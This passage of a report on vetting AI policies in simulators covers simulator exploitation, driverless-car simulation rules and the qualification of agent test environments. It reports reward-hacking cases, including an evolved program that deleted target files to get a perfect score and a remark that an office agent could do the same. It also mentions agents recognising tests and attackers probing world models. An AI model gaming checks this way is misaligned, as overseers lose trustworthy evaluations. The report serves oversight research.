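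Lehman and colleagues collected early examples of what they call unintended debugging. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated swimming creatures. Some twitched small body parts very fast, because the simulator's errors in calculating rapid motion added up to free energy. In a later project with soft robots, the simulator took longer time steps for smaller bodies. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which sank into the ground between time steps. The simulator pushed them back out, and the robots used the push to vibrate along the ground.

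The most worrying example for vetting is Robert Feldt's 1997 attempt to evolve a controller that brakes aircraft landing on a carrier. The search produced nearly perfect controllers almost immediately, and Feldt became suspicious because the problem was hard. The controllers were applying a force too large for the computer to store, so the value wrapped round to zero and the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or pilot. This would have been a very poor way to stop a real aircraft, but a regulator who looked only at the scores would have approved it.

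The scoring layer can have similar faults. One program-repair system had to make its output match a set of target files. An evolved program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave it a perfect score. An office agent with access to its own test files could do the same.

Policies also exploit learned world models. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot entirely inside a world model to lift a box. One policy moved the hand into a lifting pose, and the box teleported into its grasp. Another kept the hand at a distance and pulled the box towards it with an invisible force.

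The researchers then ran these policies on the real robot, recorded what happened and retrained the world model on the recordings. They did this seven times, adding 4.4 hours of data to the original 16.5. A policy trained in the final version lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts. Testers can safely let a robot grasp at empty air, but they could not try an exploitative insulin policy on a patient, so they would have to check an insulin simulator against existing clinical data.

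*PlayWorld* (2026) fine-tuned a robot policy inside a world model that had no such repairs and was trained mainly on successful human demonstrations. The policy exploited failures that the model had misidentified, and it then succeeded less often on the real robot. The most common error in such models was "hallucinated success", which leads to false approvals because the model shows the robot completing a task that it would really have failed.

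Exploitation isn't always severe. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual scores in 30 test episodes of one simple balancing task. The study suggests its policy did well because it looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. A vetting run is usually much longer, which gives errors more time to build up.

### Why some errors will always remain

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if there are two policies that it ranks one way and reality ranks the other way. In symbols, where J is a policy's expected score:

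J_model(π) > J_model(π′), but J_real(π′) > J_real(π)

The paper proves that, for a large, continuous set of policies, a model ranks at least one pair the wrong way round unless it gives every policy the same score or ranks them all in their true order. Outside those two cases, a model cannot make only harmless errors, such as scoring two unequal policies as equal, without also reversing a ranking.

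The theorem doesn't show how large the reversal is or whether a developer would ever encounter it. The two policies might be almost equally good. The paper therefore also defines a standard that tolerates some error, and calculates how far ahead a model can predict while still meeting it. A regulator can't realistically eliminate every reversal, so the practical goal is to find the large ones.

Inspecting suspicious runs by hand is slow, so some researchers have automated it. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a separate model to score how unrealistic each simulated run is, so that a robot policy doesn't learn from the worst ones. A tester could use the same scores to decide which runs to investigate first. But Wang and colleagues warn that shared data and internal representations can make a model and its evaluator fail together. For example, if neither was trained on data that includes a box slipping,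 the simulator may never produce a slip and the evaluator may still score its runs as realistic.

### Disagreements and recorded events

When no real trial is possible, a tester can look for scenarios where two simulators disagree most. MultiSim, for example, can search for such scenarios.

However, many differences between simulators are not errors. Xiao, Liu and Wang (2023), in *PHYFU*, considered but rejected comparing physics engines directly. Engines may use different but legitimate models of how a soft material deforms, and they advance time by different numerical methods, some of which gradually drain energy from a moving system while others preserve it. A tester should therefore look for differences that change the verdict, such as a crash in one simulator and a comfortable stop in the other. Even then, the search will miss any hazard that both simulators leave out.

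Recorded events provide a better reference. *PlayWorld* collected more than 500 clips of real robots, gave world models the start of each clip and the robot's actual movements, and compared the predicted images with the real ones. One model was trained on six hours of human demonstrations and another on six hours of a robot playing freely with objects. The second model's image error was only 2% lower than the first's on successful runs, but 8% to 18% lower on failures such as slips, collisions and missed grasps. Replaying only the successes would have shown almost no difference between the models.

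*WorldFailBench* (2026) also checks what kind of failure occurred and when. Some world models predicted success rates well but got the type or timing of failures wrong. They often understated how much a change in the scene would affect success, which could hide the conditions in which a policy becomes unsafe.

Replay can check a simulator's predictions only for recorded actions, and a new policy may behave in ways that no recording covers. If the policy under test brakes two seconds earlier than the recorded driver did, the recording can't show how the driver behind would have reacted.

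### Physical laws and automated code testing

Checking a simulator against physical laws can reveal errors without a real-world experiment. When objects collide without outside forces, their total momentum must stay the same. On a symmetrical road, the result of a car cutting in from the left should mirror the result of the same cut-in from the right. In a diabetes simulator, a meal must not add more glucose to the blood than its carbohydrate could supply.

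Xiao and colleagues used another law to test four physics engines automatically. In a predictable system without friction, two different starting states can't lead to the same final state. The researchers took a valid starting state, changed it slightly, and checked whether the engine broke this law. They also tested the engine's gradients, which a learning algorithm uses to adjust its actions. More than 70% of random starting states for a robot arm were impossible, such as those with the hand inside the floor, and would have caused false alarms. So the researchers began with a valid state and ran the engine forward to collect others.

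Of 80,000 inputs, 5,932 (7.4%) produced errors. About 340 of these had no obvious fault and may have been false alarms. The number of underlying bugs was much smaller, because one bug can affect hundreds of inputs. At the time of publication, the researchers and the engines' developers had traced seven bugs and fixed two. They describe one in each engine:

| Engine | Fault | Could it affect a vetting run? |
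|---|---|---|
| Nimble (Stanford) | Applies impulses twice when several objects collide at once, doubling total momentum | Yes |
| Brax (Google) | Checks for contact only at the end of each time step | Yes |
| Taichi | Compiles the gradient code incorrectly | No, only training |
| Warp (Nvidia) | Loses some gradients when it reuses stored code | No, only training |

Most of the errors were in the gradients, which matter for training a policy but not for running a finished one. The fault in Brax is similar to the one that let the soft robots vibrate along the ground.

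The law's assumptions also limit what this test can find. They exclude friction, which determines whether a car can stop on a wet road. A simulator can also obey every law of mechanics but leave out ice or make drivers far more polite than real ones.

Faults that users have noticed provide broader but less precise evidence. *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorted 500 video clips of physics failures into 17 types. Violations of gravity made up 40%, violations of Newton's laws 28.2%, impossible body movements 13.8% and faulty collision detection 13.2%.

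Those shares are weak evidence about simulators used for vetting. The clips came from video games, and players upload visible faults like a police car floating above a street, not a braking distance that is 10% too short. Even these visible faults were hard to detect automatically. The best tool, based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, correctly classified 69.2% of clips in a set that was half faulty and half normal, where guessing would get 50%. Newer models would probably do better.

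### Many testers on one simulator

A shared simulator concentrates all this effort in one place. Suppose 100 researchers look for faults, and each has a 2% chance of finding a given fault within a year. If they all examine the same simulator, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 87%. If they divide their time equally among ten simulators, the chance of finding a given fault in any one simulator is 18%. Repairing the shared simulator also improves the testing of every policy, rather than only the tenth that would be tested on one of ten simulators.

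Some evidence supports this benefit. A Brax user found the contact fault independently of Xiao and colleagues, after getting poor training results. But the calculation assumes that researchers search independently, and those who use similar methods will tend to miss the same faults. Extra scrutiny of the code also can't reveal that real patients have low glucose more often than virtual ones, because finding that out requires patient data.

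An undisclosed fault in a shared simulator is also worth more to whoever finds it. If a fault can turn a rejection into an approval worth $2 million, it could be worth up to $20 million when ten developers use the same simulator, compared with $2 million when each uses a different one. Attackers have a similar incentive. *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) describes how they could probe a world model to map its blind spots and exploit them after deployment. If the simulator is shared, they might be able to use what they learn against every policy it has approved. Parmar suggests limiting how many queries outsiders can make, but that would also hinder researchers who want to report faults.

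A $50,000 reward for reporting a simulator fault might attract a student or an independent researcher, but it won't persuade a developer whose approval depends on the fault. Developers would need a duty to report faults, with penalties for concealing them. The regulator should pay most for faults that make dangerous policies look safe, because developers have the least reason to report those. A report should include a scenario or policy that reproduces the fault, and evidence from a recording, a physical law or a real test that the simulator is wrong.

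### Disclosure, repair and renewed vetting

If the regulator publishes a fault in the simulator before it is repaired, policy developers can tune their policies to it, but keeping the fault secret leaves the operators of approved policies unaware of a possible danger. The regulator could tell affected operators immediately, give the simulator's developers a fixed period to repair the fault, and then publish it. If the fault could already be hurting people, the regulator should warn the public without waiting for the repair.

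Repairs can fail or cause new problems. When physicists corrected a model of carbon that had allowed all the atoms to occupy the same point, the next search found a solution that broke a different physical law. Xiao and colleagues had to test an older version of Nimble because an update had introduced a bug that caused repeated crashes. Each confirmed fault should therefore become a test that every later version has to pass. Amigo and colleagues took a similar precaution by retraining after each round on all the data collected so far, which should help keep a new repair from undoing an earlier one.

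The regulator then has to retest the policies it has already approved. If it kept full records, for some faults it can rerun only the affected scenarios. After a repair to Nimble's collision code, for example, it would rerun only those in which several objects had collided at once. If the simulator left out a hazard entirely, the records wouldn't help, and every policy would have to be tested in new scenarios.

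The change in each policy's score after a repair can also suggest which policies relied on the fault. Suppose a repair raises the simulated crash rate of nine policies from 0.5 to about 0.6 per 1,000 scenarios, and the tenth's from 0.5 to 4. The tenth policy probably relied on the fault, whether or not its developer knew. The regulator should restrict that policy's use first and look for other faults it may have exploited.

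## Setting common requirements for simulators instead of a common simulator

A regulator can let developers use different simulators and require evidence that each one is accurate enough for its purpose, a check called qualification. The countries that write international vehicle rules have chosen this approach for driverless cars. For insulin dosing, the FDA instead accepted one named simulator.

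Vehicle regulators were already moving toward common requirements in 2020. Balcombe (2020), in *Certification of AVs*, explained that regulators couldn't write a track test for every combination of driving system and operating conditions, so manufacturers would have to show most driving skills in simulation. The rules would not prescribe a simulator, but might specify how to validate the one used.

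### Two UN rules with different dates

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted two matching sets of rules for vehicles that do all the driving themselves. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 under a 1998 treaty. The United States, Canada and China have joined only the 1998 treaty.

News reports gave different dates for when the rules would take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a date about a month away. *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, gave late 2026 or early 2027. A UN official quoted in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) expected January 2027.

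The notice that the United Nations (2026) issued to treaty members on 30 July supports the official's account. Regulation 185 takes effect six months after the notice, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the members object. To block it, 13 of the 62 members would have to object, which is unlikely because those who voted in June were unanimous.

The June vote established Global Technical Regulation 26, but the regulation has no single date on which it becomes binding. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each country decides through its own process whether to adopt all or part of it. China is writing a national regulation with more detailed provisions. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 2027, so American manufacturers don't yet know whether or when the global rules will bind them.

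Under the 1958 treaty, a manufacturer that gets a car approved in one member country can sell it in the others without further checks. The 1998 treaty does not provide for this mutual recognition of approvals.

### The safety case

A manufacturer seeking approval submits a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. The car must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human, but there is no single score to reach. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring after sale than on fixed tests with pass marks.

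Foretellix, which sells testing software, quotes the regulation's main paragraphs in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. The manufacturer must explain how it generated scenarios for ordinary driving, critical situations and failures such as a broken sensor, and how it selected among them. It must also explain how it measures coverage of the conditions the car will meet and how much coverage it aimed for. An assessor then judges whether the tests in simulators, on test tracks and on public roads together cover enough.

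A manufacturer can therefore use one kind of test to cover what another misses. If its simulator can't represent ice, the manufacturer could test braking on a frozen track or design the car to stay parked in freezing weather.

### Showing that a simulator is credible

The manufacturer must document what each simulator is suitable for and where its limits are. According to London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft global regulation also requires manufacturers to state the simulator's assumptions and sources of uncertainty, estimate its errors numerically, and explain any differences between simulated and real results. The draft sets no minimum accuracy, but the quality of the simulation has to be in proportion to the risk. London works for the simulator company rFpro, which has an interest in demand for detailed simulation.

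A numerical error estimate is useful because small errors can have large consequences. Suppose a simulator understates braking distances by 5%, and a simulated car travelling at 108 km/h stops just short of a stationary lorry. With steady braking, the real car would hit the lorry at 108 × √0.05, or about 24 km/h. A manufacturer who knew about the error could require the simulated car to stop with at least 5% of the initial distance to the lorry to spare. But an estimate based on dry roads doesn't indicate the error on wet ones.

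A written statement of a simulator's limits lets the assessor ask for other evidence where the manufacturer knows of a gap, but it doesn't help with gaps nobody has noticed.

Some driving systems also need more from a simulator than others. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, Japan has asked the UN working group to consider special requirements for systems in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions. A manufacturer can't easily test such a model by giving it the exact positions of other cars, so the simulator also has to produce realistic camera images.

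### Tests by the approval authority

The authority can also run or order its own confirmatory tests. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed text explaining how assessors should choose scenarios for these tests, GlobalAutoRegs reports. An assessor could consider how the driving system works, where the manufacturer intends it to operate and what the safety case claims about it. The scenarios could fall inside the intended operating conditions, at their edge or outside them. The tests could also be virtual, in which case the assessor should choose scenarios the simulator can handle.

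According to GlobalAutoRegs, the engineering association SAE International proposed letting assessors ask for scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence, or for variations on those it had run. This would make it harder for a manufacturer to report only the cases its car handles well.

A virtual confirmatory test run in the manufacturer's own simulator will repeat any error in the simulator's physics. Track tests can expose such errors, but their chance of doing so depends on which scenarios are tested. If the simulator gives the wrong result in 1% of scenarios, 20 random track tests have an 18% chance of including at least one of them. If the assessor instead picks the 20 tests at random from scenarios at the edge of the operating conditions, and the simulator is wrong in 10% of those, the chance rises to 88%.

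Track tests may not be part of every approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, a June 2026 amendment to the global regulation clarified that its detailed provisions for confirmatory track tests apply when an authority conducts or requires such tests.

Assessors will also need more guidance. In September 2026 the United Kingdom listed mismatches in Regulation 185, where some requirements have no instructions for assessing them and some instructions match no requirement. The forum may adopt a guidance document in March 2027, and a working group has until January 2029 to propose amendments, including to the provisions on credibility and testing.

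### The earlier EU regulation

Four years earlier, the EU adopted similar rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, travel on a predefined route or park themselves. It too combines tests with documentation from the manufacturer, and it includes criteria for judging simulator results. It also sets parameters for the traffic scenarios that both manufacturers and authorities use, so tests of different vehicles should have more in common than if each manufacturer chose its own scenarios.

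*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (edited by Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) gives voluntary guidance on assessing a simulator's credibility. A manufacturer following it describes the simulator and how it is managed, checks that the software computes what its designers intended (verification), and compares its results with reality (validation). Manufacturers can satisfy the regulation by other methods instead.

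Manufacturers also set their own safety target. The regulation suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as an example. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets that target through driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 1,000 cars driving day and night for more than three years. Simulators can supply the missing evidence only if they model very rare events accurately.

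### ISO/PAS 34506

In November 2026, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 34506:2026, a method for qualifying the simulators used to test automated vehicles. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, no internationally agreed method existed before. Researchers from the University of Warwick and Transport Canada led the work. Manufacturers can use the results in an application under Regulation 185, but they still have to meet the regulation's requirements.

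The method examines how well the simulator performs, how its developers built it and how testers use it. To see why all three matter, suppose a simulator closely matches braking tests on a dry track. A year later, a developer changes the tyre model and nobody repeats the comparison. An engineer then uses the new version to test the car on snow. The original performance check was sound, but the results on snow are unreliable because the developers didn't recheck the simulator after changing it, and the engineer used it in conditions the check didn't cover.

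The standard is too new for anyone to know whether qualified simulators lead to fewer wrong verdicts. It may also need changes for learned world models. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a driverless-car company that contributed to the standard, hopes it will be extended to the latest simulation methods.

### Running one scenario in many simulators

Shared file formats let testers run the same scenario in different simulators. ASAM, an industry standards group, maintains OpenDRIVE, which describes roads, and OpenSCENARIO, which describes how vehicles and people move and what triggers each action. Without them, a regulator that wanted the same cut-in tested in ten simulators would need someone to build it separately in each one.

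A shared file doesn't guarantee the same test, because each simulator supplies its own vehicle dynamics, sensors and graphics. Suppose a file describes a car that starts to brake at 72 km/h on a wet road, 40 metres from stationary traffic. A simulator that halves the tyres' grip on wet roads might give a stopping distance of 51 metres and report a crash, while one that ignores the wet-road setting would give 25 metres and report a pass.

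If ten manufacturers run the same 100 scenarios, each in its own simulator, and one gets much better results, its car may be safer or its simulator may be more lenient. A regulator could learn more about which by running one simple reference policy in all ten simulators. If that policy crashes in about 20 scenarios in each of nine simulators but in only 2 in the tenth, the tenth simulator needs investigation.

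Scenarios also need to be stored somewhere. In the slides, Balcombe envisaged an international database of scenarios drawn from crash records, risk analysis and developers' experience, but nobody had decided who would run it. Six years later, rules for exchanging such information are still among the UN working party's priorities for 2027. If the database is public, an assessor would still need some secret scenarios. The database could also lack scenarios for mistakes that human drivers rarely make, such as taking a person pictured on a bus for a pedestrian, because crash records mostly describe human drivers.

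### Weaknesses of the compromise

Manufacturers now know what kind of evidence to submit, and they remain free to use different simulators. But the regulator loses comparable scores, the main benefit of a shared simulator. London says direct comparisons are extremely difficult because accuracy depends on how a simulator is configured. An ASAM group is still working on common measures of quality.

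Coverage figures have the same problem. One manufacturer might divide driving conditions into day or night and wet or dry, test all four combinations, and report 100% coverage. Another might distinguish five kinds of weather, four levels of light and three of traffic, which makes 60 combinations. The first manufacturer's four tests would cover at most 7% of those. Under Regulation 185 the assessor has to judge whether each method is reasonable, but can't rank the two cars by their percentages.

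The rules also don't require a second simulator. In the black-ice example, giving each of the ten driving policies its own simulator still left each policy with a 10% chance of false approval. A manufacturer that uses one simulator is in the same position, except that track and road tests partly check the simulator's results. These tests work best for hazards that testers can stage safely or that are common enough to meet on the road.

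Common criteria can make simulators more reliable for the hazards the criteria cover and less reliable for other hazards. Suppose the criteria include ice, and the chance that any one simulator lacks it falls from 10% to 1% as a result. The expected number of false approvals among the ten policies then falls from 1 to 0.1. But suppose the criteria leave out ice, and developers spend their money on whatever the assessor will check. If the chance of omission rises to 50%, the expected number of false approvals rises to 5, and the chance that all ten policies pass rises from 1 in 10 billion to about 1 in 1,000. Even without shared code, the simulators would have similar gaps because their developers had prepared for the same check.

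Validation data can cause the same problem. If every developer validates its simulator against the same recordings from sunny test tracks, all the simulators could pass while misrepresenting rain. A regulator could use a common set of recordings to compare simulators and a different set, chosen by the assessor, to check each one.

These criteria may soon spread beyond driverless cars. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) reports that most participants at a May 2026 workshop wanted to use the new text for automated driving as the basis for virtual testing under other vehicle rules. They had not yet agreed on credibility levels, how to treat uncertainty, or safety margins. Reusing the text would save work, but any omission in it could also affect vehicles covered by those other rules.

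Mutual recognition creates another single point of failure. If one country's authority accepts a weak safety case, the manufacturer can sell the car in every other country that applies the regulation. Manufacturers have a reason to apply where they expect the easiest assessment, especially when the rules leave so much to judgment. A UN workshop on implementation, which began meeting in October 2026, could reduce differences in how authorities interpret the rules, but they could also all adopt the same wrong interpretation.

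Monitoring after sale may catch some of these errors. Deaths are too rare to provide quick feedback, but near misses are more common. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission tested two indicators of crash risk on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, distance to the vehicle ahead would identify the crash 88% of the time, and time to collision would identify it 83% of the time. If cars on the road follow others much more closely than the simulator predicted, the manufacturer has reason to recheck both the car and the simulator before anyone is hurt.

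### Qualifying simulators for language-model agents

No comparable standard seems to exist for the simulated offices, customers and websites that developers use to test language-model agents. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* comes closest. It describes voluntary principles under which whoever deploys a system must first show that any learned environment used to train or test it is valid for that purpose. It also recommends keeping a record of simulator versions and asking whether anyone has independently tested how well results carry over to reality. The principles were written mainly for models of the physical world and set no accuracy thresholds.

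The three parts of ISO/PAS 34506 could be adapted to a simulated office:

| Part | What a tester could check | Real-world reference data |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Whether simulated colleagues and software respond as real ones do | Recorded work sessions, and people doing the same tasks |
| Development | Whether results change when a new language model plays the colleagues | A fixed set of recordings to rerun after each update |
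| Use | Whether a simulator validated on coding tasks is also valid for email | Incident reports from agents that handle email |

Some of this reference data already exists. Researchers have compared simulated users with people doing the same tasks, and a qualification test could limit how much more cooperative simulated users are than real ones. Recordings of real work are harder to obtain because they contain private messages and company secrets. A regulator could keep the recordings on its own computers, compare each simulator with them there, and show developers only the results.

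Developers can also compare a simulator's forecasts with what the agent does after release. OpenAI's forecasts from recent conversations were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. A regulator that allowed 10 incidents per 100,000 responses might therefore require a forecast below 5.7 per 100,000. But this margin would sometimes be far too small, since one of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 was about 20 times too low.

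Rare misbehaviour also takes a lot of data to measure. If it occurs once in 100,000 responses, a million real responses will contain about ten cases, and the measured rate will have a standard error of about 32% of its value. A regulator can't wait for ten real cases of serious harm, such as leaking a customer database. It would have to rely on near misses, such as attempts that an access control blocked, and on trials with real software and fake data.

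An agent simulator also needs a check of how often the agent recognises that it is in a test, which matters less for most driving simulators. A simulated office that seems real to one model may be obviously fake to its successor, so the tester would have to repeat the check for each new model, even if the simulator had not changed.
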